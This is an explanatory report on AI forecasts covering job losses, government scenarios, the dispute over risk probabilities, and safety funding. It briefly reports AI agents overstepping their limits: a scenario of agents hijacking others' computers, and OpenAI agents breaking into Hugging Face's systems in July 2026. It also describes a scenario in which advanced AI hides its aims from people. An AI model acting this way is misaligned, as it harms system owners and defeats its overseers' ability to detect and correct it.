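Managers have so far expected more job cuts than they made. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a global survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. The share expecting a reduction in the following year is 39%. A forecaster could reasonably discount that figure by about half, though one year is a short record and AI has improved since.

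### Are young workers already losing out?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, provides the best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment among young workers. It uses American employment data. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other groups after generative AI spread, while older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. One simple explanation is that AI does the routine work companies used to give to beginners, and experienced staff check the results.

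Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but they could also see which employers had adopted AI. If AI had caused the decline, it should have been steeper at those firms, but it was not clearly steeper there. Other researchers report that the mix of occupations in the United States has been broadly stable. They also report that wages in exposed sectors have not fallen, although one might expect them to fall if demand for the work had collapsed.

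The Danish result is a serious objection, but it doesn't rule out that expectations about AI are reducing hiring. A firm that expects AI to do a junior analyst's work next year may leave the post empty now, before adopting any AI. Axios reported in 2025 that chief executives everywhere were discussing this, and said its own managers had to explain why AI couldn't do a job before they could fill it. Some of the missing jobs would then be a result of forecasts like Amodei's rather than of AI, and the forecasts would be partly self-fulfilling. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is, but researchers could ask firms each quarter what they expect AI to do and compare the answers with their vacancies.

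Fear that AI will take young people's jobs can matter even if AI is not taking them. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses, and this was the most common fear in every state. Brown and Rothschild (2026) report in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that concern about finding work was rising sharply by October 2026.

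### Two views from inside Anthropic

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay arguing that AI had not noticeably raised unemployment. He and a colleague had compared occupations where people use Claude to automate many tasks with occupations where they don't. This helps separate the effects of AI from those of a recession or a trade war, which would affect both groups. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment had not risen faster in the first group. McCrory argued that every occupation still includes tasks Claude can't handle, and that Claude works best for people who already know the subject.

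McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed occupations had softened, but his method is poorly suited to measuring this. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Amodei's warning is mostly about people in this position.

McCrory made a checkable forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026) adds that he named evidence that would change his mind, such as unemployment rising in exposed occupations relative to others, or expert knowledge becoming less valuable to people who work with AI agents. Newspapers presented the essay as a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory's one-year forecast ends in July 2027 and Amodei's five-year forecast ends in 2030, so both could prove right.

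Anthropic's economists have also studied why the company's staff expect so much more from AI than the public does. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The table also draws on two accounts of their survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) for working hours and growth, and DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026) for unemployment.

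| Expectation for 2030 | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% agree | 91% agree |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work | 5% of workers agree | More than half agree |
| Average share of their working hours AI could cover | 28% | 75% |
| Unemployment rate | 8% | Over 12% |
| Economic growth implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

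In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that the groups agree about how AI affects jobs but disagree about what AI will be able to do. This is Cunningham's position, and it may well be true of these two groups, though it isn't true of Karger's economists.

The growth figures can't settle the matter, because nobody in the survey forecast them. The researchers calculated them by feeding people's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. The model applied the same economic assumptions to everyone, so any difference in the results had to come from beliefs about AI. Its growth estimates are also far higher than those of most economists. Using the expectations of ordinary Americans, it calculated growth of 5.4%, while Karger's economists forecast 3.3%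 even if AI surpassed people at most tasks.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers try a version of this model. In it, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth, and knowledge workers' job prospects worsen only when the economy grows faster than it ever has. Amodei likewise imagined 10% growth alongside 20% of people without jobs. If he and the model are right, mass unemployment caused by AI should come with an extraordinary boom, visible in the growth figures. Unemployment of 10% with growth of 1% would look much more like an ordinary recession.

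Anthropic's staff have the advantage of working with the newest models every day. McCrory thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy, according to DoNews. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that, by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. But the number of junior hires can rise even as their share falls, if total hiring grows. Anthropic's employees chose to work there partly because they expect AI to matter, and many of them will become rich if it does. Most other firms lack their skill with AI and their reasons to use it.

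### What lawmakers did

American lawmakers have mostly tried to measure AI's effect on jobs. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many vacancies they had left empty, because of AI. Hawley justified the bill with projections that AI could push unemployment to 10% to 20% within five years. Those are Amodei's figures, so his warning seems to have reached Congress. New York State had already added a question about automation to the form that firms file before mass layoffs.

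The bill's best feature is its question about unfilled jobs, since layoff counts miss most of the possible damage. Its weakness is that each company decides what counts as "because of AI". The Labor Department would learn more if firms also reported how much they use AI. Researchers could then compare heavy users with similar firms that use little, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark.

Other forecasts went further on weaker evidence. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's Democratic staff on the Senate's health, education and labour committee published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff had asked ChatGPT about each occupation, a method that at best measures jobs' exposure to AI and automation. Sanders used the estimate to argue for a 32-hour working week and a tax on robots, and the committee held a hearing on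 AI the week it was published. The Trump administration had already directed the Labor Department, in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), to study AI's effects on work and to fund rapid retraining for displaced workers where it had money available.

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement titled "We Must Act Now" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Cunningham was one of the four organisers. The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, and that the risks included large-scale job displacement. They called for more research and for new policies and institutions to help workers benefit from AI. They gave no probabilities and named no particular law, which probably helped so many of them agree. Fortune (2026) read the statement as an admission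 that economists are "flying blind".

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, one of the signatories, made a more specific forecast, telling Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief* that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. This was a notable change for a prominent sceptic, who had calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. His forecast doesn't imply 10% unemployment, because many displaced workers would find other jobs. House Democrats held a listening session on AI the day after the statement appeared, and support was growing among them for a moratorium on new data centres.

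### Which policies depend on the forecast

Karger and colleagues asked people which of six policies they supported, and asked economists how each policy would affect labor force participation by 2030. The economists gave one estimate for the future they expected and another for a future with rapid AI progress.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Expected change in participation (rapid progress in brackets) |
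|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, up to $25,000 a year for two years | 72% | 79% | +0.5 points (+1) |
| Unemployment benefit of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 62% | 64% | 0 (0) |
| Federal spending of 0.4% of GDP to speed up AI | 56% | 45% | 0 (0) |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37% | 48% | −2 points (−2) |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 31% | 55% | 0 (0) |
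| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 57% | +1 point (+2) |

The public's economic forecasts were similar to the economists', but the public was four times as likely to support guaranteed jobs. The economists disliked the policy they expected to raise labor force participation most, and supported better unemployment benefits, which they expected to have no effect on it. Both groups were evidently judging costs and fairness as well as effects, so a more accurate forecast would not resolve their disagreement over policy.

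Retraining and better unemployment benefits are reasonable whether or not Amodei is right, because people lose jobs for many reasons. Karger and colleagues cite a study of an American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, which found that this kind of help shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. The programme paid for itself. The forecast matters more for deciding the size and content of a retraining scheme. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect care and service work to grow to 57% of the labour force by 2050, while the public expects it to shrink to 42%. A government that retrains office workers as carers is relying on the economists' forecast.

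The reporting bill would also be useful under any forecast, and would improve the next one. Amodei's token tax would be useful under any forecast in one respect, because it would adjust to the outcome, raising more as AI revenue grew. At 3%, it would raise about $3 billion a year from the $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026, enough to retrain 120,000 people for a year at $25,000 each. Axios wrote that the tax could eventually raise trillions. Raising $1 trillion a year at that rate would take $33 trillion in revenue, more than the American economy produced in 2025.

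A basic income is much harder to justify without a forecast of mass unemployment. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, and the economists expect it to reduce labour force participation by 2 percentage points, nearly as much as the difference in participation they expect between slow and rapid AI progress. A moratorium on data centres would give up the benefits of AI to prevent job losses that may never happen. Either policy could be justified if half of entry-level office jobs were about to disappear, but the evidence so far falls well short of showing that.

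Congress could pass such measures in advance, to take effect only if the damage appears. The Obama administration's economists suggested something similar in 2016 but didn't say what level of job losses should trigger it. The unemployment rate would be a poor trigger, though it is the obvious one. If Congress set the threshold at 8%, the help would never start in the rapid-progress scenario, because unemployment reaches only 6% in 2030, even though about 7 million fewer people would have jobs than if progress had been slow. A trigger based on the share of people with jobs, measured separately for those in their twenties, would respond to workers who give up looking and to graduates who never get a first job.

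## Government scenarios and the dispute over putting probabilities on AI risk

In 2023 the British government wanted to prepare for AI in general rather than for a specific problem such as job losses, but its experts disagreed about how capable the technology would become, who would control it and how many people would use it. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, responded with five scenarios for 2030 and gave no probability for any of them. Other official bodies have since done the same. Some researchers think governments are right to keep probabilities out of decisions about the worst AI risks. Others reply that every decision about a risk assumes some probability, stated or not.

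### How Britain built its scenarios

GO-Science worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), its staff and more than 70 experts began with 27 open questions and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. They described two extreme outcomes for each. For access, one was a few big companies controlling AI, and the other was start-ups and open-source developers running it everywhere.

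Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 32 combinations. The staff compared each outcome with every other and threw out combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the office kept five that it considered diverse and interesting. The office wrote a story for each and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
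|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Open access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and ask what it would change. The office also left out scenarios with good outcomes, on the grounds that most of its experts thought these would require government action.

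Officials were meant to use the scenarios in three ways. In backcasting, they choose the future they want and work backwards to find the steps that lead to it. In stress-testing, they try a policy in each scenario. For example, a licence for AI developers might work in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", where a few companies control the technology, but fail in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where anybody can download a powerful model and alter it. The third use is to test a plan against a sudden shock, such as governments becoming dependent on technology companies. GO-Science also identified some "low regret" actions that would help in all five futures: reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use them, and building international cooperation.

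The scenarios all described troubled futures and gave no indication of how likely these were. When researchers showed them to 32 members of the public, the participants found risks easier to imagine than benefits. GO-Science acknowledged that its design had probably contributed to this, though some participants had been worried before they saw any scenario.

### What had happened by 2026

Each scenario includes events in 2025 that lead to it. GO-Science didn't offer these as forecasts, but they allow a rough check. The right-hand column below draws mostly on GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which replaced the original set in June 2026.

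| Scenario | Imagined for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts chip supplies, and open-source developers learn to manage with less computing power | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025, after American export controls had restricted China's chips |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes companies towards narrow, specialised AI | General-purpose systems kept improving, and the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending from 2023 to 2025 |
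| AI "Wild West" | AI products from authoritarian states compete worldwide on price | China came to lead in models that anyone can download |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A breakthrough in design ends doubts about further progress | Models learned to reason before answering, and the software tasks they could complete half the time grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 |
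| AI Disappoints | Investors flee, causing a brief financial crisis | Investment grew |

GO-Science had said that the real future would mix elements of all five scenarios, and it did. Five loosely worded scenarios will nearly always match something, so the matches deserve little credit and the mismatches are more informative. In "AI Disappoints", AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks. Real systems had passed that point by 2026, so this scenario was ruled out, at least for capability, in under three years. A department that had prepared equally for all five would have put a fifth of its effort into this one.

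In another scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source agents of the late 2020s hijack other people's computers to finish their tasks. GO-Science concluded that rules might need to reach beyond the large companies. AI agents did break into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, as the scenario anticipated, but they belonged to OpenAI, one of the large companies.

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword to the 2026 set that departments have used the earlier scenarios to test policies, and GO-Science adds that they are in regular demand. McLean does not name any policy that officials changed as a result. Civil servants evidently find the scenarios helpful, but this does not show whether the scenarios have improved any decision. Publishing one policy as it stood before and after a stress test would provide some evidence.

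### The newer official scenarios

For the 2026 set, GO-Science worked with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department, made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, and wrote five new scenarios. AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one. One scenario, "Augmented Growth", is fairly hopeful, which partly corrects the pessimism of the earlier scenarios.

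The office again declined to estimate likelihoods. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that more data and calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty. That claim is too strong, because three years of data on what AI could do were enough to rule out most of the "AI Disappoints" scenario.

In February 2026, the OECD published four scenarios of its own in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it slows, AI in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at mental work. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities because the experts they consulted had little confidence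 in their ability to predict the pace, and the evidence didn't rule out any of the four scenarios. The scenarios cover only capability, so a labour or health ministry has to work out the social effects for itself.

The OECD's work also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of AI risks by an international group of experts, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The report's writing team had also advised Hobbs and colleagues.

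The British and OECD scenarios differ on the lowest plausible outcome. In the OECD's lowest scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025. In GO-Science's scenarios, even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. Events so far fit GO-Science's assumption better, because by September 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem and so could no longer stall at the 2025 level. But progress could still stall at a higher level, and leaving that possibility out amounts to forecasting that it is too unlikely to matter. A British official who relied only on the new scenarios would never test a policy against it.

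Governments have paid for numerical forecasts before. American intelligence funded the tournament that made Tetlock's superforecasters famous, though it covered world events in general. In Britain, GO-Science says that the government's Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute are analysing how automation might affect productivity and growth. Models for this kind of analysis produce numbers, and if those numbers come with probabilities, officials could compare them with the scenarios.

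### The case against probabilities

The best-known argument against using probabilities of existential risk from AI in policy is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. In their view, people should ask for the evidence behind a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, just as they would if a forecaster gave an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years.

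Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a sceptic of such a figure. One is to base it on how often similar events have happened in the past, using what is known as a reference class. A car insurer can do this because thousands of similar drivers have had accidents. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened, and the proposed substitutes, such as the Industrial Revolution or the extinction of animal species, reveal little about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but that the trend would reflect today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

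The second way is to calculate the figure from a theory that people have good reason to trust. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of recorded small ones, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

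That leaves judgment, which a forecaster can defend with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found support for this: short-run accuracy had no clear link to long-run risk estimates. They also note that the estimates diverge widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it very close to zero. Comparing the high end of one group with the low end of the other exaggerates the gap, but the medians, 3% and 0.38%, still differ by a factor of about eight.

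Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical argument is that track records can't be used to identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. G's forecasts differ from the true probability on only about one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. The Brier score squares errors, so errors this small barely affect it. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of F scoring better.

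This argument is weaker than it seems, because F and G answer different questions in the example, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, the luck would mostly cancel, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. A simpler check needs far fewer. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 95% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). So if a forecaster gives each event a 1% chance and none happens, the 1% was probably too high. The main difficulty is finding 300 events that resemble the end of humanity.

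Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. They don't object to companies using such forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects, on which forecasters can build a relevant track record.

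### The replies

Hickman (2024) answered in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who has been right about AI progress. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks probabilities and scenarios complement each other. The two sides are closer on AI progress than their essays' titles suggest, but they disagree about whether the probability assigned to a unique or very rare event should influence a law.

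Another common reply is that a decision about a risk implies a probability even if nobody states one. GO-Science's own method is an example, because its staff were judging likelihoods when they discarded 19 of the 32 combinations as incoherent or implausible. GO-Science also describes its shocks as "possible, but not likely" and writes that AI will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030.

Words can also hide disagreement. GO-Science called a scenario plausible if its experts generally felt it could happen. Yet some of them thought the outcomes in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" were implausible by 2030, while others thought them plausible enough to plan for. If the first group meant 0.1% and the second meant 20%, the difference would matter to a minister, but the label "plausible" would mostly obscure it.

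People can also interpret numerical probabilities differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor think a real techno-optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower. A median of 3% can hide as much disagreement as the word "plausible" unless the forecaster also publishes the range.

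### A decision about downloadable models

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a costly policy is a restriction on publishing AI models for anyone to download. Suppose a government could make companies wait a year before publishing their most capable models. The delay would cost $5 billion in lost products and research, and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster that year. Halving a 1% chance would save $5 billion on average, so the delay is worth imposing if the chance without it is above 1%.

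If forecasters' estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, they won't settle the matter, because the threshold lies in the middle of that range. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the government can't honestly tell developers they must wait because of the numbers. But the same estimates would be adequate for other versions of the policy. Every forecaster would favour the delay if it cost only $50 million, which would put the threshold at 0.01%, and none would favour it at $100 billion, which would put the threshold at 20%.

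A government could refuse to impose the delay without believing that the risk is below 1%. It could believe the risk is 2% and still hold that it may not restrict people on evidence this weak. That principle is coherent, though the people who would die in the disaster haven't consented to the risk either. One reader of the essay made the related objection that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

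The calculation also leaves out that a government can end a delay but can't undo a release. This favours waiting if the year will bring useful evidence, such as the result of a large laboratory trial. Otherwise, the government will have spent $5 billion and will face the same decision again.

### Policies for many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. GO-Science's low-regret actions follow the same idea. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy for the future that occurs. The table gives invented losses, in billions of dollars, for four policies in three futures.

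| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 400 | 300 |
| Strengthen defences | 10 | 20 | 250 | 150 |
| Restrict AI now | 80 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Prepare restrictions and impose them if a stated sign appears | 5 | 35 | 160 | 60 |

If progress takes off, for example, restricting AI at once is best and costs $100 billion, so doing nothing has a regret of $300 billion. The prepared restrictions never cost over $60 billion more than the best policy, although they aren't the best policy in any future.

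A government that chooses this way still needs probabilities, but rough ones are enough. If slow and continued progress are equally likely, preparing restrictions has the lowest average loss whenever the chance of a take-off is between about 5% and 45%. Officials who put that chance at 10% and at 40% can therefore agree to prepare and wait, though one who put it at 1% would do better just to strengthen defences. A government that looks only at the largest regret ignores how likely each future is, so adding a sufficiently terrible scenario to the table can change its choice. The result then depends mainly on which scenarios it counts as plausible.

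Waiting for a sign also works only if officials see it. If they missed half of all take-offs, the prepared restrictions would cost an average of about $280 billion in a take-off future, and restricting AI now would be the better choice whenever the chance of a take-off exceeded about 22%. In GO-Science's "Take-Off" scenario, the most advanced AI hides its aims, and the incidents that might reveal them look isolated or doubtful. A law triggered only by an obvious accident could therefore fail in the kind of take-off it was meant to address.

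Officials may also have little time to react. In both of GO-Science's slower scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and in "Take-Off" AI outperforms experts from 2029. An official watching capabilities might be unable to tell these futures apart until 2028, and would then have about a year to act. GO-Science sensibly asks officials what they would need to measure to know which future they were heading towards. A government that chooses a sign to watch for should also say who will declare that it has appeared. Otherwise the government can reinterpret the sign later, as companies can with their own safety thresholds.

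Strengthening defences avoids some of these problems because nobody has to recognise a sign first. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is better prepared for an AI-assisted cyberattack, an ordinary one or a software failure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems behave as intended is only one. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, make a similar case for American infrastructure, where they think AI use is growing faster than the ability to protect against its risks.

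Resilience costs money every year, and much of what it pays for will sit unused. Governments can't protect everything, so they still have to judge whether a cyberattack on hospitals is more likely than an epidemic. In the table, stronger defences are the best policy if progress continues, but they leave a loss of $250 billion if progress takes off.

The case for making resilience central also depends on forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues expect powerful models to remain widely available, which makes it less useful to rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them. They also expect the pace of change to depend on people and organisations, as it did with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor had used the same example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If AI instead began to improve itself within months, hospitals and legislatures would have little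 time to adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues test for that possibility by having AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and asking experts to review the resulting papers. The reviewers rejected the first batch, and the team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models. If reviewers began to accept such papers, there would be reason to rely less on slow institutional reform. A government could decide now how it would respond to that result.

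## Using forecasts to choose which safety work to fund and do

A foundation that wants to reduce AI risks has to choose which research projects, policy groups and training schemes to fund, and a researcher has to choose what to work on for the next several years. Both choices depend on which harms seem likely and how much time is left to prevent them. Several influential organisations say forecasts guide these choices, but few can point to a decision that a forecast changed.

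### From a list of harms to a ranking

People who rank problems usually ask how large each one is, how much extra work would reduce it, and how many people already work on it. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the challenges of advanced AI first by these criteria. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important of these challenges.

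The number of people already working to prevent a harm can matter more than the size of the harm. Suppose harm A would cost society $100 billion and 10,000 people are working to prevent it, while harm B would cost $20 billion and only 100 people are. If doubling the workforce would cut either harm by a tenth, each new person would prevent an average of $1 million of harm A or $20 million of harm B.

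The expected arrival date of advanced AI affects which safety work to fund, because the work has to be finished by then. Suppose a foundation has $5 million and can fund one of two projects. One takes two years and would prevent $10 million of harm, and the other takes six years and would prevent $20 million. Either project is useless if advanced AI arrives before it is finished, and two groups of forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive.

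| | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives within 2 years | 20% | 5% |
| AI arrives in 2 to 6 years | 50% | 20% |
| AI arrives after 6 years | 30% | 75% |
| Value of the two-year project | 0.8 × $10m = $8m | 0.95 × $10m = $9.5m |
| Value of the six-year project | 0.3 × $20m = $6m | 0.75 × $20m = $15m |

The two-year project is better under the early forecast and the six-year project is better under the late one. If the foundation thinks each forecast is equally likely to be right, the two-year project is worth $8.75 million and the six-year project $10.5 million. The two-year project becomes the better choice if the foundation gives the early forecast more than about a 73% chance.

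If the foundation could learn for certain which forecast was right, it would choose the better project and get $11.5 million on average. That is $1 million more than it gets by funding the six-year project without knowing, so it should pay up to $1 million to find out. Real studies are less reliable. A study that picked the right forecast 80% of the time would be worth about $250,000, but one that was right 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because even if it favoured the early forecast, the foundation would give that forecast only a 70% chance and would still fund the six-year project.

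The forecast dates also affect the choice only if the projects are fairly close in value. The two-year project is the better choice under both forecasts if the six-year project would prevent less than about $13 million of harm, and the six-year project is better under both if it would prevent more than about $27 million. A funder may therefore learn more from estimating what a project would achieve than from forecasting when AI will arrive.

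### The forecasts that Open Philanthropy bought

In 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the website Metaculus. The tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and prizes for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023.

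AI improved faster on benchmarks than the forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected. Forecasts of economic measures, such as technology companies' market value, were also slightly too high, though this could have been chance. The errors cancelled out across all the questions, so a funder who looked only at the overall result would have seen no bias.

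Prieto used a log score, which is higher when forecasters put more probability close to the true answer. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible range scores zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus' questions about quantities, and about 30% of them did no better than an even spread. Forecasts with longer horizons were about as accurate as the others, and accuracy was no better on questions that attracted more forecasters.

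Prieto mentions no grant that changed because of the forecasts. They may have influenced how the funder's staff thought about AI, but there is no public evidence of it. Some of the questions also seem to have little to do with grant decisions. One kind was about the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which Prieto notes mostly run scientific simulations. Another was about how many papers researchers would post in a particular field, a number that may depend mainly on conference deadlines over a period of six months.

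There is better evidence that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament influenced a funding decision. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the Institute's chief executive writes that the tournament partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. The forecasters had expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and the tournament suggested that benchmark scores had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. The chief executive has an interest in claiming this influence, but the published call for proposals does cite the tournament. AI progressed faster than the forecasters expected, but their error hardly mattered for this decision because the field would need new tests either way.

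### What the funder does now

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It still pays for forecasting through other funds, and its grantmakers often predict how their own grants will turn out.

Coefficient Giving spent $168 million on technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The head of this work says one reason for the increase is that transformative AI is now expected sooner.

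Coefficient Giving also has other reasons to spend more. It expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. It is also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, which earlier expected dates for transformative AI can't easily explain. The head of its AI work says most of that work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off. Earlier dates probably sped up the spending, but it is impossible to tell by how much.

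The effect on staff time is clearer. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff explain that as their expected dates moved earlier, they put more effort into finding people for work that no good applicant had offered to do. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. It is too early to know whether they chose well.

Coefficient Giving also has a team, launched by Claire Zabel in 2025, that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The organization's other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across possible arrival dates. Detailed plans for early arrival seem to be rare elsewhere. One commenter on an essay about AI timelines had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) if little time remained.

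### Career advice that rests on a date

In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people prepare for AGI, which it defines as AI that can compete with humans on almost all mental tasks, or at least the most economically valuable ones. Its original reason was that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. It planned to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and acknowledged that this would leave those areas more neglected.

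80,000 Hours later changed the date but kept the plan. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) now says "within the next decade". According to a footnote, AGI seems more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, although neither period gets more than a 50% chance. Perhaps the plan suits both dates, or the date was never the main reason for it. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and it argues that AI risks could deserve priority even if AGI is not close, because a system that was good only at biology could still help someone make a pathogen. A difference of a few years matters more to a reader deciding whether to begin a doctorate.

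Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed three futures with Qureshi (2026), from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau, and argued that not everyone should bet on the earliest. A senior official can influence policy today, whereas a new graduate may have far more influence in ten years. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd suggests that people ask when their own impact would peak rather than exactly when AGI will arrive.

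The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to his own work. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and in *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. By transformative AI, he means a system that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038. One commenter gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If that would also make the book too late, the book would lose half its value rather than a fifth, and a shorter project might well be better.

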